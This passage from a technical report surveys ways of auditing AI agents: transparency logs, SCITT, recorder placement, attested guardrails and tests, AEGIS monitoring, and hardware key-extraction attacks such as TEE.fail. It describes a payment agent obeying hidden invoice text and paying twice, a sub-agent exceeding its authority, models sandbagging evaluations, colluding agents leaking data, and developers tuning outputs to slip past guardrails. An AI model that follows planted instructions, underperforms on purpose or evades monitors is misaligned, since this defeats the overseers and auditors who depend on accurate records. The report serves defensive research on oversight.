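| 14:12 | Payment service | act-3: €700 accepted from sub-agent | del-1 |

The agent's records show one correct payment. The payment service recorded a second one three minutes later, for which the sub-agent has no record. The two payments total €4,900, so a check against the €5,000 limit would not reveal a problem. But the manager approved a single payment, and the delegation record allowed only one. By comparing the two sets of records, the auditor learns that a record is missing and that the sub-agent exceeded its authority.

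The comparison depends on the trace identifier. If the sub-agent chooses the identifier and sends it in an HTTP header (a line of information that accompanies a web request), it can put a different one on the €700 payment. The draft also allows the identifier to be included in the access token, the signed pass that lets the agent use the service. The agent can't alter it there without invalidating the token's signature. An auditor can also ask the payment service for every request made with the agent's credential, regardless of the trace identifier.

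The draft is not yet consistent about who writes an action record. In its overview, the agent writes action records and services write their own "service records", but in its definition, the action record is made at the boundary where the action took effect. A final version will need to settle this, because the auditor can find a contradiction only if both sides describe the same event.

### How a log receipt works

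The bank that noted the value 32 was acting as a simple outside witness. A transparency log does this job for many records at once, usually with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single one remains. With the toy hash, a log of four records with the hashes 30, 58, 73 and 12 gives:

- first pair: 3058 leaves 51
- second pair: 7312 leaves 37
- both pairs together: 5137 leaves 93

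The final value, 93, is the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. When the company registers the third record, it gets a receipt containing the signed root and the two hashes needed to reach it, 12 and 51. An auditor who has the record joins 73 to 12 and gets 37, then joins 51 to 37 and gets 93. This check, called an inclusion proof, requires about twenty hashes for a log of a million records, and the auditor doesn't need to read the other records.

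A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, 51, when the log had two entries. The operator now supplies 37, and the auditor joins 51 to 37 and gets the new root, 93. The first two records must therefore be unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had changed the second record's hash from 58 to 11, the new root would be 49. With a real hash function, the operator could not find a value that gives 49 when joined to 51.

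A dishonest operator can still keep two trees and give each reader valid receipts from one of them. To detect this, someone has to compare the readers' roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator showed the readers different histories. Where one compromised log would be too great a risk, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several logs and checking that they agree.

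A receipt shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the record is true. The log also contains no trace of a record that nobody submitted.

### What SCITT specifies

The IETF has standardised the roles around such a log under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The specification is Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which became RFC 9943 in June. They designed it for supply chains in general, where a buyer may want to know what a manufacturer stated about a product and when. The process has four steps:

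1. An issuer signs a statement.
2. A transparency service checks the statement against its registration policy, the rules for what it admits.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt.
4. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and anyone with the two public keys can check both.

The service must also register its own policy in the log, so an auditor can find out which rules applied when the service admitted a record. The auditor can do all of these checks without the issuer's help, which is important if the issuer is the company under audit.

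RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. A companion specification for the interface used to submit statements and fetch receipts is in the final editing queue, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page. The specifications for the log are therefore much more settled than the formats for the agent records that would go into it.

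### Where to put the recorder

The choice of recorder determines which events can leave a record at all.

| Placement | What it can record | How a record can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent runtime | Everything the agent handles, including prompts and any visible reasoning | Whoever takes over the runtime can drop or falsify it |
| A more privileged part of the same TEE | Every call that has to pass through it | The host can block delivery, and some calls may take another route |
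| At the service | The request as it arrived, and the reply | The service can leave it out |
| With an independent custodian | Nothing itself, since it keeps what others send | The sender can withhold it |

A recorder inside the runtime is the easiest to build and the only one with direct access to the agent's reasoning. Kühlewind and Birkholz permit it but warn that the recorder may collude with the agent. They suggest either using an independent recorder or registering records in a transparency log. Registration prevents a company from later denying or changing a record, but it cannot make a compromised recorder write one.

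Omega, the system that puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine, uses the second placement. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Sato, 2026) proposes a similar design, in which a small "governance kernel" in an attested environment records permission changes, human decisions and blocked actions, and signs the record with a key tied to that environment. Sato calls the record non-suppressible because neither the agent nor the operator produces it. This is convincing for the agent if the kernel's isolation works, but the operator still controls the host that carries the record to the outside world and could withhold it.

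Neither the agent nor its operator can tamper with a recorder at the service, which is why the €700 payment came to light in the example. However, a payment service has no record of what the manager approved or what the agent was told, so its records can contradict an agent's log but cannot replace it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe an arrangement that needs fewer resources, in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with, over their existing connection. They point out that this requires more trust in each agent's operator than an external store would. But a company that wanted to delete a record would have to persuade its counterparty to delete the copy.

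### An independent custodian

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes the fourth placement in detail. The company that operates the agent writes and signs a record of every "material action", which covers any action that transfers value, changes a contract, uses regulated data, seriously affects a person, or commits an outside system to something that is hard to undo. The company sends the record to a custodian that has no financial or operational interest in the agent's behavior. The custodian runs the transparency log and issues the receipts. If the same organisation operates the agent and acts as custodian, the guarantee against tampering is void.

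Emirdag uses a chain instead of a tree, with two more inputs than usual:

**new link = SHA-256(hash of record || previous link || time of action || agent's identifier)**

The custodian can check these links without reading the payments. But comparing records that are far apart in the chain takes longer. To show that record 10 belongs to the same history as record 1,000, the auditor has to recalculate 990 links.

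Each record also has a sequence number, and the custodian must reject a record whose number does not directly follow the last one. If the host loses record 17 on its way to the custodian, the custodian must reject record 18, and the gap becomes obvious. Emirdag argues that a gap is evidence of suppression even when an attacker controls the software that captures the actions.

That argument works only if the software numbers a record before somebody suppresses it. Compromised software could skip the €700 payment and give the next payment the next number. The custodian would then receive an unbroken, validly signed sequence and issue receipts for all of it. Emirdag requires the company to keep its signing key in a hardware security module, which makes the key hard to steal, but the module, like the custodian, has no way to count the agent's payments. The payment service's record is better evidence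 of this kind of omission.

If the latest record is missing, no gap appears until the next one arrives, which could take a long time for an agent that rarely acts. A recorder could submit a short record every hour even when nothing has happened, so that an hour without a record would be a warning.

The profile makes it harder to write records after the fact. The custodian admits a record only if the company claims to have captured the action within the previous 300 seconds. The rule does not limit the delay between the action and its capture, so the company could submit a March payment in September. However, the record would contain both dates and come after every record from the summer.

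Emirdag's format has no dedicated field for hardware evidence, and it identifies the agent's software by a text string that the company supplies. On its own, the custodian can therefore show that a record has not changed since it arrived, but not that an approved runtime wrote it. The draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

### A common format for conversations

Interaction records are a practical difficulty because every agent product stores its conversations differently. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format, which Kühlewind and Birkholz name as their main candidate for conversations between users and agents. A record contains information about the session, followed by a list of entries. Each entry is typed as a user message, model reply, tool call, tool result, passage of reasoning or system event. Software can sign the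 whole record and submit it to a SCITT log.

The format also records whether an entry came from a human, an AI, a mixture of the two or an unknown party. This would help an auditor of the Northgate payment check whether the manager typed the approval or another agent generated it, provided the software labelled the entry accurately.

The researchers want such records to show where an agent's actions differed from what people intended. One example is an agent that has permission to read files but uses its tools to change a production system. They also mention agents whose visible reasoning does not match the process behind their actions. In that case, the record can preserve the visible reasoning but can't show the underlying process.

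### What the law requires

The same draft compares record-keeping rules from eleven laws, standards and guidelines, and Emirdag cites several more from finance. The minimum periods for keeping records vary widely:

| Rule | Whom it concerns | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | High-risk AI systems | 6 months |
| PCI DSS, an industry standard | Organisations that handle card payments | 12 months, with 3 months immediately available |
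| US federal memorandum M-21-31 | Federal systems, including cloud services | 12 months in active storage and 18 more in cold storage |
| EU rules under MiFID II | Investment firms | 5 years |
| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers | 3 or 6 years, depending on the record |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events. Emirdag describes this as requiring tamper-resistant logging, but the sentence that Birkholz and colleagues quote from the article requires only that the recording be automatic. A log that the company writes and keeps itself could meet that requirement. Some of the article's more specific duties, such as recording which people verified a result, apply only to certain biometric systems.

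The high-risk category includes AI for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. An agent that pays supplier invoices doesn't clearly belong to it. Even if it did, a company that kept records for the six-month minimum could lawfully delete the records of a payment made on 20 March before an auditor arrived in October. A contract with the auditor or the payment service may therefore need to set a longer period, which should also apply to the attestation evidence and old reference values.

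### Problems the architecture does not solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the payment service in the example had left out the €700 payment, nothing would have contradicted the agent's log. A service that charged a customer twice by mistake would have a motive to omit a payment from its records. To detect the omission, the auditor would need a source outside the exchange, such as the company's bank statement.

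The architecture also fails if the operators of all the roles collude. A payment company, a payment service and an auditing service that agree on a false story can write matching records, and the log will issue genuine receipts for them. Using several logs and verifiers increases the number of parties that would have to collude. In Emirdag's profile, two colluding parties are enough, because the company and the custodian can together invent or remove records and an auditor could not tell from the receipts. Emirdag calls this the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system.

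The last exclusion is the model's alignment. An agent may stay within its permissions and still act against its user's interests, for example by always choosing the more expensive of two approved suppliers. Even if every party kept complete and accurate records of those choices, the auditor would still have to judge whether the choices were reasonable.

### The proposed working group

Under its draft charter, the proposed AUDIT working group would produce an architecture, standard record formats, extensions to protocols such as HTTP, and deployment advice. The charter excluded audit policies and compliance rules, so a standard from the group would define how companies write a record but not which actions they record.

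The IETF declined the first request for a meeting in July. Its highlights of that month's gathering in Vienna list five "Birds of a Feather" sessions, initial discussions where engineers gauge interest in a topic (IETF, 2026). Three were about AI agents, but AUDIT was not listed.

The proposal got its session at the next IETF meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda allowed 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of draft solutions. Speakers were to present use cases from consumers, from companies that set up cloud systems, and from the auditing of audio and text. Even if a proposal wins support at such a session, the IETF's steering group must approve a charter before a working group is created.

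### What shared identifiers reveal

The trace identifier that lets an auditor join records also lets other people join them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the San Francisco meeting, warns that services could use such identifiers to connect a person's activities in different contexts. An airline's website can already learn that somebody looked at flights. An agent's records might add that the traveller has a medical condition, has a fixed budget, and is going to a job interview that their employer does not know about, which is more than any one of the companies involved needs.

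Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend putting only a hash of a conversation in a public log and keeping the text elsewhere under access controls. The company can then delete the text when the retention period ends, although the hash remains. Short entries, such as the €4,200 payment, are easy to guess from their hashes. Emirdag's profile has this weakness because it requires the company to remove at least one field from every payment record and keep a hash of the original, but does not require a salt.

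Even a log of hashes reveals when and how often an agent was active. If the payment company registers a burst of records every night before a takeover announcement, an observer may learn something valuable without reading them. Emirdag therefore recommends protecting this information as strictly as the records themselves.

To prevent services from combining their records, an agent can use a different identifier with each one, but somebody then has to keep the list that connects the identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that the organisation where the task began could replace the earlier part of the chain with an opaque code and store the key to it. This protects the manager's privacy, but the auditor of the payment agent would have to get the key from the company under audit. Their other suggestion avoids this dependence by encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor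 can read it. However, the auditor has to be chosen before the payment is made, and can then follow the person's activity across every service the agent used.

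## What a verified runtime shows about the agent's behaviour

Suppose Northgate Paper's next invoice contains a request, in white text on a white background, to submit the payment twice. The payment agent runs version 2.5 of the runtime, its model and prompt template match their reference values, and the evidence is fresh. The agent treats the hidden text as an instruction and pays twice. Its measurements are the same before and after the payment because nobody has changed a file.

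*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and research on identifying agents, traces this problem to the difference between the integrity of code and the integrity of intent. A TEE can confirm that the running code is the code somebody loaded, but it will run a hijacked agent just as it runs any other, and the agent's credentials will stay valid.

Restricting what the agent reads helps a little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that software in a TEE can be restricted to documents it fetches directly from named sources, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored one. But a genuine source can still contain hostile text, as when a social media site carries its users' posts. Recognising such text is an unsolved machine learning problem that cryptography does not solve.

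An agent can also make a bad payment without any attacker, for example if the approved model fails to detect that two invoices are for the same delivery. Measuring the weights identifies the model but does not show how often it makes this mistake.

Besides the code's identity, researchers have therefore tried to attest a check that surrounds the agent, the result of a test, or the agent's behaviour while it runs.

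### A public guardrail around a private agent

A guardrail is software that inspects an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks any that break its rules. Developers often advertise one, but their users cannot see whether it is running. Publishing the whole agent would let users check, but many developers regard their system prompts as trade secrets.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* avoids this by dividing the software into a public wrapper, which contains the guardrail, and the private agent. It works as follows:

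1. The TEE measures the wrapper and starts it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
3. A user sends an input. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and obtains a response.
4. The wrapper calculates **d = Hash(input, response)** and requests an attestation that contains both d and the wrapper's measurement.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the public source code, and recalculates d from the input and the response.

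Anyone can read the wrapper's code and see that it requests an attestation only after applying the guardrail. A valid attestation with a matching d therefore shows that the guardrail processed this response, without revealing anything about the agent's prompt to the user.

The researchers built a prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on an AWS Nitro Enclave. A small server inside the wrapper is the agent's only route to a language model, so the guardrail can inspect every prompt, tool call and reply. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

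To test the proofs, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, which confirms that the measurement, signature and hash detect these changes. The tests did not include attempts to get a harmful answer past an intact guardrail.

The enclave made everything somewhat slower:

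| Task | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in the factuality test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The machine cost 18.5 times as much to rent, mainly because an enclave has to hold all of its software in memory, but the rent was still only 19 cents an hour.

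### Why the proof is not a proof of safety

The researchers warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their system as proof of safety. Their own measurements of the guardrails are a good reason:

| Guardrail and category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unsafe content | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3, safe content | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Loki, false statements | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
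| Loki, true statements | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of unsafe content that the guardrail flagged, precision is the share of flagged content that was unsafe, and F1 combines the two. Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe content, and an unsafe response that it misses gets the same valid attestation as a harmless one.

A dishonest developer can deliberately get harmful answers past the guardrail. Because the guardrail has to be public, the developer can experiment with it in private until a harmful answer passes, then load an agent that produces answers of that kind. The paper's example is a financial news agent that misleads its readers and attaches a valid proof to every message.

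The private agent also runs inside the enclave, next to the guardrail. If the agent can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the check. The researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts and no executable code. A developer's own tools would then have to go into the public wrapper.

In the prototype, Llama Guard ran at an outside service, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict, but the user has to trust that the service ran the right model. In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the wrapper hashed only the response, not the input, so a developer could pass off "Yes, that is safe" as the answer to a different question.

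Some of these weaknesses matter less for payments. The payment agent's guardrail could include an ordinary rule, such as allowing only one payment per invoice number. This rule wouldn't have to judge language, so it would stop the second payment however persuasive the hidden line was. But somebody would have to think of the rule beforehand, as with the policies in Omega.

### Attesting the result of a test

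A company can publish a good test score for one model and then run another. Outsiders who want to repeat the test face a standoff, because the company will not hand over its weights and the auditor will not reveal the questions, which the company could use to train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which the two secrets meet only inside an enclave:

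1. An enclave starts from a public image, creates a pair of keys and attests to the public one.
2. The company and the auditor check this attestation. The company then sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test program and the model from interfering with the enclave's own software.
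4. The enclave publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that covers the hashes of the model and the test.
5. Another enclave later serves the model to users. It fetches the attestation from the log and shuts down if the model it receives has a different hash.

Each reply to a user comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. A user who gets a dangerous answer can show it to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

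The design's pseudocode leaves the score out of the data that the hardware signs, although the text describes the score as bound to the model and the test. A working system would need to include the score in the signed data, or someone could publish a false score alongside a genuine attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU, so they had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight and run it on an ordinary processor:

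| | Enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for the processor without an enclave, and the ratio in the table rises to about 48 with one. Most of that comes from not using a GPU. Allen and colleagues report that the overhead for a Llama model of this size is below 7% on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

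A company may also have to compress a large model to fit it into the test enclave. The system can then attest that the compressed model came from the full one, and the company may serve the full model based on the compressed model's score. That score seems to be weak evidence of how the full model performs. In the prototype, the two versions differed by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, though part of the gap came from a difference in how much text each could take in.

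Even if the deployed model is exactly the one that was tested, its test results may not show how the agent will behave. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and an enclave would attest such a score like any other. The test also covers only the model, whereas the payment agent combines that model with a system prompt, tools and incoming invoices.

The whole procedure relies on trusting Amazon, which makes the enclave. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let each reader choose which maker to trust. But the weights and questions would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any of them could expose both.

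### Attesting how a model came about

A running agent cannot show what data went into its model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, deal with this by producing evidence during training. Their system runs an operation in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU and hashes the inputs and outputs. The hardware then signs those hashes along with the name of the operation and a challenge.

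| Operation | What the evidence identifies by hash | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, design of the model, settings, finished model | This data and these settings produced this model |
| Fine-tuning or compression | Starting model, method, settings, any new data, new model | The new model came from the old one in this way |
| Evaluation | Model, test data, score | This model got this score on this test |
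| A reply in a conversation | Model, prompt, conversation so far, reply | This model gave this reply in this context |

The verifier does not have to see the data, because a trusted authority gives it reference values. The authority might state, for example, that a certain hash belongs to a dataset it has examined. In this approach, called property attestation, the hardware establishes which dataset the company used, and the verifier relies on the authority's judgment that the dataset is acceptable.

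A verifier can chain together evidence from several operations. If one piece shows that a company fine-tuned a model on approved data, and another shows that a model with the same hash wrote a reply, the verifier can trace the reply back to the data.

Large datasets posed a difficulty because they don't fit into protected memory. Training software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, so a hostile host could let the system hash the dataset and then replace a record before training uses it. The system therefore hashes each record as it reads it. An ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every random order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead:

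**dataset hash = h(record 1, its number) × h(record 2, its number) × … , divided by a large prime, keeping the remainder**

As a toy example, take three records whose hashes are 5, 7 and 11, multiply the hashes, and divide by 97. The product is 385 and the remainder is 94, whatever order the software reads the records in. If the host replaces the second record with one whose hash is 8, the product is 440 and the remainder is 52. Each hash includes the record's number so that the host cannot return record 9 when the software requests record 2.

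On a server with an Intel TDX processor and an H100 GPU, the measurements added the following time:

| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics for a large collection of books | 332 min | 577 min |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 min | 425 min |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
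| Answering one prompt with Llama 3.1 8B | 15 s | 43 s |
| Answering 50 prompts in one conversation | 227 s | 256 s |

Hashing a record takes two to three milliseconds whatever the software does with it, so the overhead is small for heavy work such as training and large for simple statistics. Answering one prompt takes almost three times as long because the system must first hash 15 gigabytes of weights, but it does this only once in a longer conversation.

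The researchers used the Tamarin Prover to prove that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay this evidence. As with Omega, the proof does not cover physical attacks or side channels.

For the double payment, the evidence about the conversation would be the most useful. The hidden line is part of the text the model read, so its hash is in the evidence. An auditor with the transcript can confirm that nobody has removed the line and work out why the agent paid twice. But the system has no operation for a tool call, so the payment would still need an action record.

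### Private code and updates

Both systems let a company keep its model secret, because an outsider only needs to check that the hash in the audit result matches the hash in the evidence from the running machine. The source code of the payment agent's runtime can stay secret in the same way, since an auditor can publish a verdict on its hash and a build inside a TEE links that hash to the launch measurement.

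An audit's verdict applies only to the version tested. Outsiders cannot tell from a new hash whether the company has corrected one word of the system prompt or added a backdoor, so they cannot judge how much of the old audit still holds. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the serving enclave shuts down when it receives an updated model, and the company has to repeat the test before serving that model.

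Automated tests are quick to repeat. The MMLU run in the table took under nine minutes, so a company could schedule one for every release. An auditor who reads code needs days or weeks, though reading only the changes since the last version may be enough. Until the audit is finished, the company must choose between the audited version and a newer, unaudited one, which is difficult if the update fixes a security flaw. A payment service could accept the new version for small payments during that time.

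Evidence of fine-tuning can help an auditor see what changed in a model, because it shows that version 2 is version 1 fine-tuned on a particular dataset. It doesn't show that version 2 would get the same score as version 1.

### Attesting what the agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests the agent's behaviour instead. AEGIS is for agents on supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and machines. It addresses the hijacked authorised agent, which has valid credentials and permission to read the files but follows instructions that an attacker has planted.

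Each agent gets a signed profile of what its task requires. The profile can list permitted files, network addresses and tools, and set limits on running time, memory and the amount of data the agent may send. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's job number so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive profile.

Monitoring then works in a loop:

1. A small program in the Linux kernel notes when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to a server, sends data or starts another program.
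2. Once a second, a collector on the same machine signs a bundle of these observations and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and with the activity of other agents. For example, it raises an alarm if one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, since the two may be passing data covertly.
4. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

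Li and colleagues staged four attacks on a 256-core AMD server, three times each. AEGIS detected all twelve:

| Attack | What gave it away | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared data file | Forbidden file, unauthorised address | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | Unauthorised address | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool that returns instructions | Sensitive file, data transfer | 519 bytes |
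| Two agents that work together to leak data | Forbidden file, covert exchange between agents | 503 bytes |

With one-second intervals, detection took half a second because each attack began halfway through an interval. With ten-second intervals, it took five seconds. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time with one-second intervals, but the kernel program slowed a continuous stream of file reads by 28%.

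Half a second is fast, but AEGIS reports a violation only after it has happened. A cryptographic key can be as short as 32 bytes, so even the smallest of these leaks could have contained one. A payment instruction may also be irreversible by the time the verifier sees the bundle.

The researchers also replayed the attacks in a simulation to compare AEGIS with other defences and to switch off its parts one at a time:

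| Defence | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS, complete | 4 of 4 |
| AEGIS without any one of its four special checks | 3 of 4 |
| AEGIS with only the rules about file locations | 0 of 4 |
| Scanning network traffic for leaks | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing file access | 2 of 4 |
| Strict sandbox | 2 of 4 |
| Analysing each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

One of the four special checks looks for phrases that attackers are known to use in planted instructions. Without it, the simulated attack through a compromised tool went undetected. This check is off by default, and an attacker can evade it by using different words.

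Six harmless workflows with 42 actions produced no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the actions were typical, a false-alarm rate as high as about 7% could still produce no alarms in 42 actions.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the profile, because anything the profile doesn't forbid counts as compliant. AEGIS can use a language model to write a profile from a description of the task, but the researchers want a person to review the result where security is important. The payment agent's double payment would probably count as compliant, because it uses the permitted tool and the permitted address. The kernel program can't read the invoice number because the data sent to the payment service is encrypted.

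In AEGIS, the word "attestation" also has a weaker meaning than elsewhere in this subject, because the evidence comes from ordinary software and the system relies on an honest kernel, collector and job scheduler. A supercomputing centre that wants to control its users' agents can reasonably trust these components on its own machines. An auditor who suspects the operator cannot, because the operator could replace the collector or sign false bundles. Running the kernel and collector in a measured guest would reduce this problem, but the researchers have not built that.

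### What a pass means

The approaches give an auditor different kinds of evidence, and each depends on somebody's judgement as well as on hardware or software.

| What the evidence covers | What the auditor has to trust | What a pass means | The double payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail | The TEE's maker, the wrapper's code, any outside service it calls, and whoever chose the guardrail | This check ran on this response | Stopped only if the guardrail has a suitable rule |
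| A test result | The TEE's maker, the enclave's software, and whoever designed the test | This exact model got this score | Possible with any score |
| The making of a model | The makers of the processor and GPU, the measuring software, and the authority that vouches for the data | This data and method produced this model | Possible with any training data |
| Observed conduct | The kernel, the collector, the verifier, and whoever wrote the profile | The monitor saw no forbidden action | Passes unless the monitor can count payments |

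A guardrail and the monitoring in AEGIS both apply to a particular occasion, so they are closer to what the auditor of a single payment needs. A test result is more useful for predicting behaviour over thousands of payments. None of them shows why the agent acted as it did. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even a behavioural contract enforced while the agent runs covers only observable actions. An agent could therefore comply with the whole contract while pursuing the wrong goal.

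The approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An auditor may know that Llama Guard checked a response but not how often Llama Guard is wrong, and an attested test could measure the error rate of the exact version in use. That test would cover ordinary inputs, and the error rate could be far higher against a developer who has spent a week looking for phrasing that gets through.

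## How attestation keys have been stolen and what follows for verifiers

An attacker who takes over the payment agent's runtime controls one guest on one server, and may lose that control when the guest restarts from its measured files. With the server's attestation key, an attacker doesn't need a guest and can use a short program on a laptop to write and sign a report containing whatever measurement the verifier expects.

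Such a report passes every step of the appraisal. The manufacturer certified the key, so the certificates and the signature are valid. The forger copies the payment service's nonce, takes the measurement of runtime 2.5 from the publisher's manifest, and sets debugging to "off". The forger can also put the hash of a key on the same laptop in the report data, so that records signed with that key seem to come from the approved runtime. The verifier issues an "affirming" result about software that never ran in a TEE.

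Intel and AMD normally certify a separate key for each processor, so a stolen key lets a forger claim to be running any software, but only on the processor the key came from. This limit doesn't protect a verifier that accepts every genuine processor, because a forger can buy a second-hand server and extract its key.

### TEE.fail

Current server processors encrypt a TEE's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted text. An attacker who watches the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets.

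*TEE.fail*, an attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, uses this weakness against DDR5, the current generation of server memory. It requires physical access to the server. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and they consider it within reach of a hobbyist.

On Intel machines, the researchers obtained the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each machine and which vouches for the key that signs attestation reports. With it, they could approve their own signing key and produce reports for Intel's TDX and its older SGX enclaves on any computer. The machines they attacked had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification software can return. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum essay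 by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged report that had nonsensical measurements and still received that status.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, however, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the widely used OpenSSL software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's designs keep the attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it. The payment agent's guest also keeps its record-signing key in memory. A company that extracted that key could sign false records on a laptop, and a genuine AMD report would still show the key as belonging to the guest.

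The Intel attack also defeated the hash that links the GPU's report to the processor's, because anyone who can forge the processor's report can insert any hash. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model interface and a programming tool without TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. Similarly, a payment record could name an approved model when a different model running on an unprotected GPU had chosen whom to pay.

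### Related attacks on server memory

Researchers had disclosed three related attacks in the previous year. All four involve tampering with server memory or the connection to it:

| Attack | Access and equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | Usually physical access to a memory module; under $10 | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | False attestation reports and backdoors in guests | AMD rated it medium severity and added a firmware check |
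| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access to the memory bus; about $1,000 | Intel Xeon, third generation | A key for signing false SGX reports | Intel called it out of scope |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Brief access to the motherboard; under $50 | Intel Xeon, third generation, and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, which on Intel can expose attestation keys | Both called it out of scope |
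| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to the memory bus; under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, fourth and fifth generations, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel certification keys, and keys inside AMD guests | Both called it out of scope |

BadRAM makes a memory module appear larger than it is, so two addresses refer to the same physical location. The attack doesn't always require physical access. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says administrator-level access can be enough if the server has a non-compliant memory module. AMD responded with the start-up check mentioned earlier.

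Battering RAM creates the same confusion between addresses but does so after start-up, so it gets past that check. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, warns that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

Newer hardware doesn't solve the problem either. Intel (2025) recommends a memory-integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both product families as affected by the later attack of that name. A company that replaced its servers to avoid Battering RAM could therefore have bought processors exposed to TEE.fail.

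Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because their encryption changed with every write. Intel gave up that protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update.

Manufacturers sometimes fix physical attacks when a firmware update is enough. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor. AMD considered the attack outside its threat model but released fixes in December 2025.

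### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

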